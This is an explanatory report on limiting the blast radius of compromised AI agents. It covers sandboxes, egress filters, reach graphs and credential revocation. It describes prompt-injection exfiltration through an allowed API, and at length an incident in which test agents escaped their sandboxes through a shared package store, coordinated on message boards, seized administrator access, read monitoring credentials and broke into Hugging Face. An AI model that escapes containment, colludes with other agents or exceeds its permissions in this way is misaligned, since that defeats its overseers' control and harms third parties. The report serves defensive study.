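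*SideKernel* (2026) notes that Amazon and several companies that host AI agents run untrusted code in micro-VMs, which are small virtual machines that start quickly. It also warns against ranking sandboxes by type alone. The sandbox built into macOS shares a kernel with everything else on the computer, but the kernel enforces the sandbox's rules, and how that compares with a virtual machine is an open question. The evidence on ordinary containers is clearer. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) found that leading models reliably escaped containers with common configuration mistakes.

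Hardening a container usually slows an agent only slightly. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to reply. Code that constantly calls the kernel slows down more.

Even separate virtual machines can't keep agents away from resources they all have permission to use. The agents may still mount the same folder, download packages from the same store, read the same cache or be managed through the same administrator account. Agents can also use the same sandbox at different times. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends a new sandbox for every session, because a reused one can pass data or hostile instructions from one user to the next.

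### Three products with different boundaries

Anthropic chose a different boundary for each of three products, based largely on how well the user can judge what the agent is doing. Its chat service, claude.ai, runs Claude's code in gVisor containers on the company's servers and keeps no files between sessions. This keeps the code from damaging the user's computer, but also from working with the files there.

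Claude Code needs those files, so it runs on the user's machine inside the operating system's sandbox. A program outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so a persuasive injection or a tired user's approval can lead it to run a command without protection. Anthropic accepts this risk for programmers, who can usually read a command before they approve it, but not for the office workers who use Claude Cowork, which runs code in a full virtual machine with fixed limits.

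In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant it an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't run to help the user fix the problem. Anthropic moved the loop that calls the model outside and kept code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits which files and addresses the code can reach. It also moved out the local tool servers, partly because some must work with databases on the user's computer. The virtual machine can no longer confine a hostile tool server, so users and administrators have to judge these servers like any other software they install.

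Code in Cowork's virtual machine can access only the folders shared with it. Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, as readable and writable, or as writable without permission to delete. A compromised agent can still do damage within a writable folder. A link inside a shared folder can point to a file elsewhere, so the software has to find the link's target before checking whether that location is allowed.

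Mounts can also undo the separation between agents. Suppose the imaginary company puts each of its five agents in its own virtual machine but mounts the shared notes in all of them. A false refund note will still reach the payments agent. Making the notes read-only for the payments agent stops that agent from changing them, but it can still read the false note and act on it.

### What an allowed address allows

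Egress control limits which outside addresses or services a sandbox can contact. In a phishing exercise, Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same instructions would have sent them too, and believes that only egress control, together with limits on file access, would have prevented it.

The aftermath showed how easily shared channels appear. Staff posted the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The researchers added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

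Another defence is to keep the credentials out of the sandbox, as Cowork does. In *Tracekit Box*, the agent's virtual machine holds only a placeholder. A program outside the virtual machine replaces the placeholder with the real credential when a request goes to an approved address, and removes the credential from any reply. As with a credential broker, a compromised agent can use the credential but not copy it.

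The list of approved addresses needs as much care as the credentials. Cowork's filter had to allow traffic to Anthropic's own service. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's account with that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's documents to that account, and the filter let them through because it checked only where the traffic was going.

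Anthropic now treats each entry on the list as permission to do anything that anyone can do at that address, whereas it had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. By allowing its own service, it had also allowed uploads to any customer's account. To fix this, Anthropic added a program inside the virtual machine that passes on a request only if it carries the token issued for that session. The check has to happen there because requests from Cowork look the same as any other customer's when they reach the servers.

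The imaginary company has a worse version of this problem with email. A network filter could restrict the inbox agent to the company's mail server, but the agent can still write to anyone through that server. Limiting the agent to replies to the customer who opened the ticket would close most of this route. The network filter can't enforce that rule because it depends on the recipient of each message, so the rule belongs in a policy check.

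Isolation also hides an agent's activity from the people responsible for monitoring it. Many companies run security software on every computer to look for attacks. The virtual machine Cowork uses appears to that software as a single closed process, so the software can't inspect what happens inside. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring. A company that moves agents into virtual machines should therefore monitor activity inside them, or it may learn of a compromise later than it would have without the isolation.

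### Tasks inside the same sandbox

A sandbox around an agent does not separate the tasks and users inside it. Operating systems have long separated ordinary programs by giving each running program its own area of memory and letting programs exchange data only through explicit channels. Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate equivalent in four agents of the OpenClaw type. Each tool's output stays in the context that the model reads when it uses the next tool, so a faulty or hostile tool can influence everything that follows.

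They then attacked the agents in several ways. Some attacks targeted things a sandbox should protect, such as the agent's own code, configuration and stored credentials. Others were attempts to cross from one user or skill to another within the same agent.

| Agent | Design | Attacks on protected files and settings that succeeded | Attacks between users or skills that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
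| OpenClaw | No sandbox by default | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| IronClaw | Runs tools in sandboxes | 1 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Nanobot | Small codebase, with its optional sandbox switched on | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| NemoClaw | Runs the whole of OpenClaw in a sandbox | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The most useful comparison is between the first and last rows, because NemoClaw is OpenClaw with a sandbox around it. The sandbox stopped four of the five attacks on protected files and settings, but none of the attacks between users and skills. In all four agents, one user could obtain a secret that another had given the agent.

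An attack counted as successful if it worked once in three attempts, so these counts show which attacks are possible rather than how often they succeed. The choice of model made some difference. When IronClaw ran on GPT-5.5, the model blacked out the other user's secret before replying, but it still let one user change another's data.

Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each user a separate session and workspace, and each tool only the data it needs. The inbox agent reads mail from many strangers, so the company could start a fresh session for every ticket. A hostile email could still affect its own ticket, but it would no longer be in the agent's context when the agent answered other customers.

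### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The tests measured how well models could find and exploit security flaws, so OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), nobody had told the agents to attack anyone outside the test.

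OpenAI ran each agent in its own container without direct access to the internet. The agents could download software packages from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. The store could reach the internet, and many runs logged in to it with the same credential.

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in the store asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and started writing their own. They could do this without a software flaw because the shared credential let them write to the store. Later that month, agents also began to reach the internet through it.

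Heavy use by the agents brought the store down on 4 July, and OpenAI's responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders rebuilt the store, removed the shared credential and blocked some of the routes that agents had used, but separate agents still shared the store. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board and had regained internet access.

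The best measure of the scale comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them all isolated from each other. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The store did not hide one user's activity from another, so agents could see what others were downloading even before they began to communicate.

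On 9 July, an agent gained control of the virtual machine that its container ran in and tried to contact the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, but the agent then got out through the package store, which had its own connection and provided a way past both the container and network boundaries.

Once on the internet, the agents found login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed. They used these together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its servers, starting on 11 July. They went from one server to administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in less than 13 hours. A single shared tool that managed access to clusters also helped them, because its credential let an agent list about 54 destinations.

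Hugging Face had little time to react. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions took place on 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to some internal datasets and several service credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models or datasets.

Separately, agents gained further access to OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents based on a different model regained administrator access to the store, using key material that an earlier run had left in a part of its cache that anyone could read. By the end of that day's activity, agents had administrator control of a research cluster that supported OpenAI's virtual machines. A virtual machine offers little protection from someone who administers the cluster it runs on. The agents had also read 956 entries in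 the company's store of secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring.

### How much the shared store explains

A shared store may not be enough to make agents cooperate. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt the first stage of the incident offline. Agents started to coordinate on a shared message board when a line in the configuration listed it, but when the line listed a package mirror instead, none of 70 agents posted anything. OpenAI's agents had stronger reasons to look for help and more practice at finding it. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 (out of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some of the models for improvising such channels.

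The replication also tested a written rule against using shared services. The rule failed, and the replication recommends keeping such services out of the sandbox. This is easier when agents have predictable jobs. The imaginary company could install every package its agents need before they start and give them no package store.

The models were partly at fault. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. In OpenAI's later experiments, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. A hundredfold drop would still leave seven of 700 attackers. The real number could be higher or lower, because the agents recruited each other and a single agent can start a board.

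### What OpenAI changed

On 19 and 20 July, OpenAI stopped the tests, disabled 311 areas of the package store that agents had used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It also began rebuilding the affected cluster. Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. OpenAI then redesigned the parts that its sandboxes had shared.

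| Weakness | OpenAI's change |
|---|---|
| Agents could leave messages and files in a common package store | Removed the store from this research environment, and is isolating, restricting or replacing other shared services |
| The store had a connection to the internet | High-risk agents may not reach the internet even indirectly, except through a controlled service that keeps copies of pages |
| High-risk code could run in containers | Such code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines |
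| A way around one network boundary was enough | Added separate network limits around the sandbox and around the cluster |
| A compromised service might change its own network limits | Added controls to stop workloads and services from changing them |

The first change matters most, since isolating each agent more strongly would not have blocked a message board that every agent had permission to reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the aim as ensuring that one compromise doesn't by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. The company is also developing tools that use its own models to test the new boundaries regularly, because a seemingly unrelated change to a system can open a gap unnoticed. Wijk and colleagues did not assess any of these changes, so the evidence that the changes work comes from OpenAI.

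### Barriers that fail together

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, but a flaw in their shared package store weakened all of them, so the number of sandboxes gave no extra protection. This is a common-cause failure, in which one flaw defeats several protections at once.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an attacker has to get past *n* barriers, and that each one fails 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, all the barriers fail with probability 0.05ⁿ. Now suppose that in 1% of attacks a shared flaw opens every barrier, and that otherwise each fails independently with probability *q*. For each barrier to fail 5% of the time overall, *q* has to be about 4.04%. The chance that all of them fail is then

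P = 0.01 + 0.99 × *q*ⁿ.

| Number of barriers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.16% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |

With the shared flaw, the third barrier barely reduces the risk, and adding more barriers cannot bring it below 1%. The company would do better to find and remove the flaw. The figures are invented, and in practice nobody knows how large the shared risk is until something exposes it.

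Agents built on the same model tend to share its flaws. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single hostile prompt can make all of them fail at once, and that their agreement can then be mistaken for confirmation.

Programs developed separately don't necessarily fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts. Other researchers repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents, using 23 models, and again found many shared failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models improve.

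Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, so buying from several suppliers helps less than it would if the models failed independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how the models behave and checking those measurements against actual failures. Combining different kinds of barriers is probably simpler, since a prompt that fools two models has no direct effect on a network filter.

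Different kinds of barriers can still share a password, a software image or a control program. Two network filters offer little more protection than one if the same administrator account can switch off both. Writing a second filter in-house to avoid shared flaws may introduce new ones. In Anthropic's products, the established hypervisors and containers held up, but a custom-built filter let the user's files out. Two mature products from different makers are usually a better choice.

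In the imaginary company, the payments agent most needs to be kept separate because it controls the money. The company could run it on its own machine, under an administrator account that has no access to the other four agents, and let that machine contact only the payment system and the notes. The other four could share a machine, each in its own virtual machine. An attacker who took over the shared machine's administrator account would control all four, including the one that can edit customer records, but would still have to get a false refund past the policy check.

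## How is blast radius measured, and what does reducing it cost?

A company can measure blast radius by drawing its agents, credentials, memory and resources as a graph and counting the resources each agent can reach. In the imaginary company, this count shows that separate credentials alone reduce blast radius much less than they seem to. The count doesn't measure how likely an attack is to succeed or how much damage it would do, so a company needs other measures too. It should also measure lost work, because most barriers stop some legitimate tasks along with the attacks.

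### Counting reach

Network engineers have long drawn attack graphs, which show the steps an intruder could take towards a target. *ATAG* (2025) applies them to AI agents. *AgentLens* (2026) looks for paths from outside inputs to dangerous operations and treats each guardrail as a condition on the path. A simple version for a team of agents has four steps:

1. Draw a point for every agent, credential, memory store and resource.
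2. Draw an arrow from each agent to the credentials it can use, and from each credential to the resources it opens.
3. Draw an arrow from each agent to the stores it can write to, from each store to the agents that act on what they read there, and from each agent to those that follow its requests.
4. Start at one agent, follow the arrows and count the resources. An agent that can only read a store reaches that store but goes no further from it.

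Let D(a) be the set of resources that agent a can reach without going through another agent, and T(a) the set it can reach by any path. D(a) is the agent's direct reach, and T(a) adds its indirect reach. For a team of n agents, the mean direct reach is

(1/n) ∑ₐ |D(a)|.

With one shared account, each of the company's five agents can directly reach all five resources, so the mean is 5 resources per agent. With separate credentials, each of the four specialists can directly reach its own resource and the shared notes, and the supervisor can reach only the notes. The mean falls to (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1)/5, or 1.8.

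Indirect paths undo most of this improvement. A compromised inbox agent can write a note that leads the supervisor to have a customer record changed and may lead the payments agent to issue a refund. The supervisor, inbox, web research and records agents therefore still reach all five resources. The payments agent reaches only two, because it reads the notes but passes nothing on. If it sent the supervisor a written report after each refund, it would also reach all five. Separate credentials cut mean direct reach by 64% but mean total reach by only 12%, to 4.4 resources.

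Now suppose the company adds two barriers. A write limit lets the inbox, web research and records agents fill in only fixed fields, such as an order number or a delivery status, on the ticket they are handling. Their notes can no longer carry instructions to the supervisor. A policy check refuses any refund that exceeds the price of a genuine order or goes to a different card.

| Agent | Shared account | Separate credentials, direct reach | Separate credentials, total reach | With write limit and policy check, total reach |
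|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Inbox agent | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Web research agent | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Customer records agent | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Payments agent | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean | 5 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 2.4 |

The last column slightly understates how far a compromised agent can reach, because it counts the payment system as inaccessible to other agents once the policy check guards it. A compromised inbox agent could still get undeserved refunds for customers with real orders.

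The supervisor now has the largest reach because it can still tell three of the specialists what to do. If those specialists accepted only fixed requests from it, such as "look up order 4417", the mean would fall to 1.8. To lower it further, the company would have to take away access that some agent needs for its job.

The mean also weights every agent equally, although attackers are more likely to target some agents than others. The inbox and web research agents read text written by strangers, so their drop from five to two probably matters more than the change in the mean.

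*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) also separates direct from effective radius, but measures the distance between an agent's possible actions instead of counting resources. In its worked example, one agent's effective radius is four times its direct radius.

### Weighting resources by damage

A plain count gives the web the same weight as the payment system. Muruaga suggests scoring each resource r from 0 to 1:

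blast(r) = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity.

Scope is the share of people and systems affected, irreversibility is how hard the damage is to undo in time, and sensitivity is how confidential the data is. In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40, a customer's personal record 0.72, and sending an outside email 0.78.

The company could use the last three scores for its notes, database and mailbox. If it scored the payment system 0.80 and the web 0.10, the five scores would total 2.80. With both barriers in place, weighted reach would fall from 2.80 to 1.18 for the inbox agent and to 0.50 for the web research agent. Both agents would reach two resources, but the inbox agent could do more than twice as much damage.

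Adding up scores misses harmful combinations. An agent that can read the customer database and also send outside email can steal the customer list, which is worse than anything it could do with either ability alone. Muruaga's system keeps a list of actions that may not occur together in one session. On the InjecAgent benchmark, the full list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% succeeded once he removed a single pair. A company should therefore look for dangerous pairs separately, though it will probably miss some.

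### Paths missing from the map

A graph drawn from configuration files shows only the paths that somebody knew about. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined 14 deployments of public software for testing agents. One program, mini-SWE-agent, gives each agent its own container, but the containers joined the same network by default. The researchers passed three fresh markers from one container to another using only the tools an agent would have. The same kind of attempt failed in Harbor, which creates a separate network for each session. A graph that recorded only that each agent had its own container would look the same for both programs.

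*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends counting everything that gives an agent power in practice, including file permissions, network routes, delegated tokens and services that will act on its behalf. A list of the tools named in the agent's prompt leaves out most of these. Such a list could easily have missed OpenAI's package store, because the store was intended to supply software, not to carry messages.

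Logs can fill some of the gaps. The graph that Ji and colleagues use in SEAgent records the calls agents make, so it can reveal a path that nobody planned, but not one that no agent has used yet. The company should also probe the system directly, much as it can test memory scopes with a harmless marker.

### A five-level scale

*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures blast radius by how far an attack gets through the layers of software around an agent. It tests data agents, which answer questions about a company's data by writing and running database queries and code. An attack's score is the highest level that any of its unauthorised effects reaches.

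| Level | How far the effect gets |
|---|---|
| BR0 | Nowhere, because the system blocks the attack |
| BR1 | One response |
| BR2 | Later turns of the same session, through the agent's plan or memory |
| BR3 | The container or sandbox in which the agent runs |
| BR4 | The host machine, the network or files outside the agent's workspace |

The researchers made 150 attempts to hijack each of four open-source systems.

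| System | BR0 | BR1 | BR2 | BR3 | BR4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataInterpreter | 76.0% | 6.7% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| DB-GPT | 59.3% | 10.7% | 18.7% | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| DeepAnalyze | 76.7% | 3.3% | 17.3% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| LAMBDA | 63.3% | 12.7% | 19.3% | 0.0% | 4.7% |

DB-GPT had the highest attack success rate, about 41%, but no attack got out of its container. DataInterpreter stopped 76% of attacks, but 14 of the 150 reached the host or beyond. The 76% also overstates its defenses, because the system often failed to connect to the database at all. Comparing only success rates would rank DB-GPT last, although its sandbox did the most to limit the damage.

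The other two systems, Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent, are commercial products that don't expose the traces needed to assign a level, so Wang and colleagues could report only attack success rates for them. Databricks blocked every attempt with five of the six hijacking techniques and 96% of attempts with the sixth. Only five of the techniques could be used against BigQuery, which let through between 0% and 24% of attempts, depending on the technique. When an attacker planted false evidence that conflicted with the real data, both systems gave the attacker's answer in 80–88% of cases. The scale doesn't cover those attacks because it applies only to hijacking.

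A higher level does not always mean more harm. A single response that discloses every customer's address is rated BR1, while writing a harmless file to the host is rated BR4. The scale also has no level for reaching another agent. A false refund rule in the shared notes would probably count as BR2, even if it led the payments agent to pay out $18,000.

### Reach, success and harm

These measures can disagree because each leaves something out.

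| Measure | What it covers | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Possible reach | Everything a compromised agent could affect | How likely an attacker is to get there |
| Attack success rate | The share of attempted attacks that work | The size of the damage, and attacks that nobody tried |
| Harm that occurred | Prohibited actions that agents carried out | Weaknesses that no attacker has used yet |

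A success rate also depends on what counts as success. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, gave harmful requests to single agents and teams, and recorded whether the system refused while planning, refused later, took some harmful action or finished the harmful task. A single GPT-4o agent finished 10% of the harmful browser tasks. In another 14% it did something harmful without finishing, which a count of completed tasks would miss. For a similar reason, Safin and colleagues counted bypassed reviews separately from unsafe actions.

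The most concrete measure is the harm agents actually caused, but it can be falsely reassuring. Wu and colleagues ran agents through 20 scenarios in which a protected log recorded every prohibited action they carried out. On ordinary tasks, the four main models tested caused harm in 0–5% of cases. When each model was instead given a record of unsafe work already in progress and told only to continue, harm rose to between 40% and 95%, depending on the model. Each scenario ran only once per condition, so the exact figures are rough, but the gap is far too large to be explained by that. A company that judged its agents by their incident record would see almost nothing wrong until one of them was told to continue unsafe work.

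A low incident count is weak evidence of a small blast radius. A compromised agent's possible reach is a better guide for designing a system, and attack success rates are better for comparing two versions of it.

### Failures that cross several boundaries

Jing and colleagues point out that many benchmarks test one boundary at a time, while real failures cross several. Suppose the imaginary company checks that the inbox agent can't open the payment system, that the notes accept entries only from known agents, and that only the payments agent can issue refunds. Even if all three tests pass, a false note can still lead to a refund, because the failure comes from the combination of permitted steps.

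Permitted steps can also leak data. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total without the North region. If only one taxpayer lives in the North, the difference is that person's tax bill. A check that looks at each query separately would allow both.

Jing and colleagues recommend that tests record the first boundary to fail, every later boundary that fails, the eventual side effects, the useful work completed and the overhead. They also recommend testing whether the record of a text's origin survives when an agent summarises the text.

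Muruaga's tests come closer to this. He assumed that the model was already compromised and inserted the attacker's tool call himself, right after the agent's first legitimate call, so the results depended mostly on the barriers and hardly at all on how well the model resisted persuasion. Of 609 such attacks, 18 succeeded. But his system tracks combinations only within a session, and in a separate test an attack split across two sessions succeeded.

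The company could do something similar with a test ticket, scripting the inbox agent to pass on a refund request that should fail and then seeing how far the request gets. If only the last check stops it, the earlier checks add little protection.

### The multi-agent security tax

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of how much security measures hinder a team of agents. It simulated a chemistry laboratory with seven agents, including a manager called Atlas and an engineer called Deng who controlled the laboratory robot. The agents' legitimate task was to improve the production of certain crystalline materials.

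After the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent one of five agents a malicious instruction meant to make the robot start a reaction that would blow up the laboratory. They excluded Atlas because of its authority, and Deng because it would probably have carried out the instruction without spreading it. They ran each of 12 versions of the instruction three times, for 36 runs for each combination of model and defence. They tested five OpenAI models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o.

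The researchers tested four defences, none of which mentioned explosions. Two were instructions given to every agent, either passive ones to beware of suspicious messages or active ones to also work against their spread. The other two, which the researchers called vaccines, placed a false memory at the start of an agent's history. In this memory, the agent had received a malicious request and handled it safely, by simply refusing in the passive version and by also warning the other agents in the active version.

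A second experiment measured cooperation as the share of harmless but unusual instructions that agents followed. For each model and defence, the researchers sent six of these instructions to each of 30 agents with realistic message histories.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
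| Passive vaccines | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccines | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The written instructions raised the laboratory's safety by about 11 percentage points but reduced cooperation by 26 to 35. Cooperation fell most with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. With active instructions, it prevented every explosion but followed only 16.7% of the harmless requests, down from 91.7%. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 Turbo to be careful, it cooperated less and explosions became more common.

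Peigné and colleagues conclude that defences tend to reduce collaboration. Their figures support this for instructions but not for vaccines, which did not measurably reduce cooperation on average. The active vaccine also had the best safety result, although its lead over the instructions is small enough to be due to chance. How much a defence reduces cooperation therefore seems to depend on how it works, and an example of good judgement (a vaccine) may reduce it less than a general warning (an instruction).

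The researchers acknowledge most of the study's limits. It tested only models from 2024 or earlier, used simple attacks and covered one kind of laboratory. It also measured cooperation by agents' willingness to follow odd requests, which is at best a rough proxy. More importantly for containment, the defences made agents more suspicious, which lowers the chance that a compromise spreads, but they didn't close any of the paths between agents.

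### What isolation costs

Muruaga measured how an actual barrier affected task completion and speed, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the AgentDojo benchmark. Task completion fell by 13.9 percentage points under a strict setting that refused every action needing approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve such actions. Completion fell most on banking tasks under the strict setting (18.8 points) and on Slack tasks with approval (13.0 points). On travel tasks, it fell by 4.0 points under the strict setting and did not fall with approval. The checks added little delay, with 99% taking no more than 0.24 milliseconds on an idle laptop processor. Lower task completion was also the main drawback of SEAgent's memory design on tasks that needed two tools.

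How much private memory hurts a team's performance depends on how its agents communicate. Hagag and colleagues compared private and shared memory in teams of four specialists running GPT-4o. When the agents talked directly to each other, they completed 81.0% of ordinary browser tasks with private memory and 97.6% with shared memory. When a supervisor coordinated them, they completed 97.6% with private memory and 95.2% with shared memory, a difference of one task out of 42. The supervisor presumably made up for the private memory by passing on what each agent needed. The imaginary company has a supervisor, so it might lose little by keeping its agents' working notes private.

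Splitting up an agent's job can also make the agents more likely to carry out harmful requests. In Hagag and colleagues' browser tests, a team of two specialists completed 38% of the harmful tasks, compared with 10% for a single agent. Each specialist had fewer tools, but it also saw less of the request and was less likely to recognise that it was harmful. GPT-5.4 never completed more than 3% of the harmful tasks, so better models may largely avoid the problem. The tests involved malicious users, not compromised agents. The result suggests that a company that divides up a job should not rely on the agents to refuse harmful work, but it doesn't justify giving every agent full access.

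Overheads can be small when an ordinary program does the checking. *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes a system for software projects in which agents can't change files themselves. They submit proposed changes in a fixed format, and a program checks each proposal, records it in a permanent log and applies it. The estimated overhead is 200–500 tokens per agent run and less than a second per logged event. A log of 86 events took about 15 kilobytes. At $3 per million tokens, 1,000 runs a day would cost an extra $0.60 to $1.50 daily.

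These figures come from two projects, one of them unfinished. Neither included an attack, and the program never had to reject a proposal. The figures therefore show that the method adds little overhead when agents work as intended, but they don't measure how well it contains an agent that misbehaves.

### Choosing a level of isolation

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends the tightest sandbox that still lets an agent do its task. This is sensible, but many barriers that leave the task possible still make it slower or less reliable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites one organisation's experience that agents with very narrow permissions made decisions from incomplete information, which can cause mistakes.

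A company can compare what each barrier saves with what it costs. If p is the yearly chance of a compromise, L₀ and L₁ are the damage it could do before and after adding the barrier, and C is the barrier's yearly cost including lost work, the barrier is worth adding when

p(L₀ − L₁) > C.

The table uses invented figures for the imaginary company, with p at 5%. Each row assumes the barriers in the rows above it are already in place.

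| Added barrier | Possible damage | Expected saving per year | Cost per year | Worth adding if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials, write limit and policy check | $400,000 → $60,000 | $17,000 | $5,000 | 1.5% |
| Fixed requests from the supervisor | $60,000 → $30,000 | $1,500 | $1,000 | 3.3% |
| Employee approval of every refund | $30,000 → $20,000 | $500 | $15,000 | Never |

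The last column is the most useful because nobody knows p with any precision. The first row is worth its cost even if the company has overestimated the danger threefold. Having employees approve every refund would lose money even if a compromise were certain, because it costs more than the damage it prevents. Requiring approval only for refunds above $100 may still make sense. If it prevented $8,000 of the damage for $300 a year, it would be worth doing at any p above 3.75%.

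The first row combines three measures because each does little on its own. Separate credentials alone leave the mean total reach at 4.4. A write limit and a policy check that trusts the payments agent's login achieve little if every agent shares that login. If the company evaluated the measures one at a time, it might reject each as a poor investment.

The company should measure how much each barrier interferes with ordinary work as carefully as it measures the reduction in damage. In the laboratory study, written instructions would have looked like a clear success if the test had counted only explosions. The company should run a few hundred ordinary tickets with and without each barrier, and count how many the agents resolve correctly.

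## How is a compromised agent cut off and the damage repaired?

A company cuts off a compromised agent by stopping it and revoking its credentials (making them invalid before they expire). It then finds everything the agent changed and rebuilds from copies the agent could not reach. Speed matters because the damage spreads over time. In the first minute after it is compromised, an inbox agent may write a single false note. By the next day, other agents may have summarised the note and acted on it, and the nightly backup may contain the results.

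### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which an attacker can use a credential. It ends when the credential expires or when the company detects the compromise and revokes the credential, whichever happens first. If L is the credential's remaining life, D the time to detection and R the time it then takes to revoke the credential, the window is

W = min(L, D + R).

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls an hour. An attacker steals its newly issued token and makes calls at the same rate, and the company notices after two hours.

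| Token lifetime | Calls if the company revokes the token at once | Calls if it cannot revoke the token |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2,000 | 24,000 |
| 15 minutes | 250 | 250 |

The 15-minute lifetime is a good defence against a thief who can't get another token, because the stolen one expires long before anyone notices the theft. Revocation makes no difference in that case. But an attacker who controls the agent itself keeps getting new tokens, because the agent renews them as part of its normal work. Short lifetimes are then a poor substitute for detection, since the attack continues until the company notices and refuses the next renewal, which allows between 2,000 and 2,250 calls.

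### Central and offline checks

Sweeney's draft requires the central server to invalidate a revoked token within one second and all tokens derived from it within five. At 1,000 calls an hour, an attacker would make one or two more calls in five seconds. These times are requirements, not measurements, and they depend on checking every call online.

A service that verifies tokens offline cannot tell when the company wants to cancel one. Niyikiza's draft relies mainly on expiry and leaves revoking individual tokens to a later document. Niyikiza suggests that a token for using a tool should last about as long as one call. A 24-hour token for delegating work gives its holder authority for 24 hours, even if its permissions are narrow. A company that needs to cancel a token before it expires could replace the issuer's signing key, but that would also invalidate every other agent's tokens.

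The imaginary company could mix the two methods. A service that only reports delivery times could accept tokens offline, while the payment system checks with the server before each refund. The payment system should not reuse earlier results, because reusing a result for ten minutes can add as much as ten minutes to R. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, checks every step of the delegation chain for revocation at each verification and never relies on a stored result.

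### Ending what an agent delegated

An attacker who controls the supervisor can derive a refund token for his own key and, unless that token is also cancelled, keep using it after the company revokes the supervisor's token. Sweeney's server and the broker in *Delegation Without Trust* therefore cancel a revoked token along with every token derived from it. Sweeney recommends chains of no more than five delegations, partly because longer chains make this harder.

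Cancelling everything can stop unrelated work when an agent has authority from more than one source. Suppose the records agent is doing one task for the supervisor and another for Maria, an employee. If the company cancels the records agent along with the supervisor, the work for Maria stops too. According to *VERA* (2026), existing mechanisms such as OAuth can't revoke one of an agent's delegations and leave the others in place.

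Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that leaving the records agent alone isn't safe either, because a job that began under the supervisor's authority could carry on under Maria's. They propose that the system record which sources of authority are sufficient for each job and which one it is using. After a revocation, a job may continue only if it switches, in a single recorded step, to a source that doesn't depend on the revoked one. Maria's job would continue, and the supervisor's would end.

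### Why a stopped agent may still act

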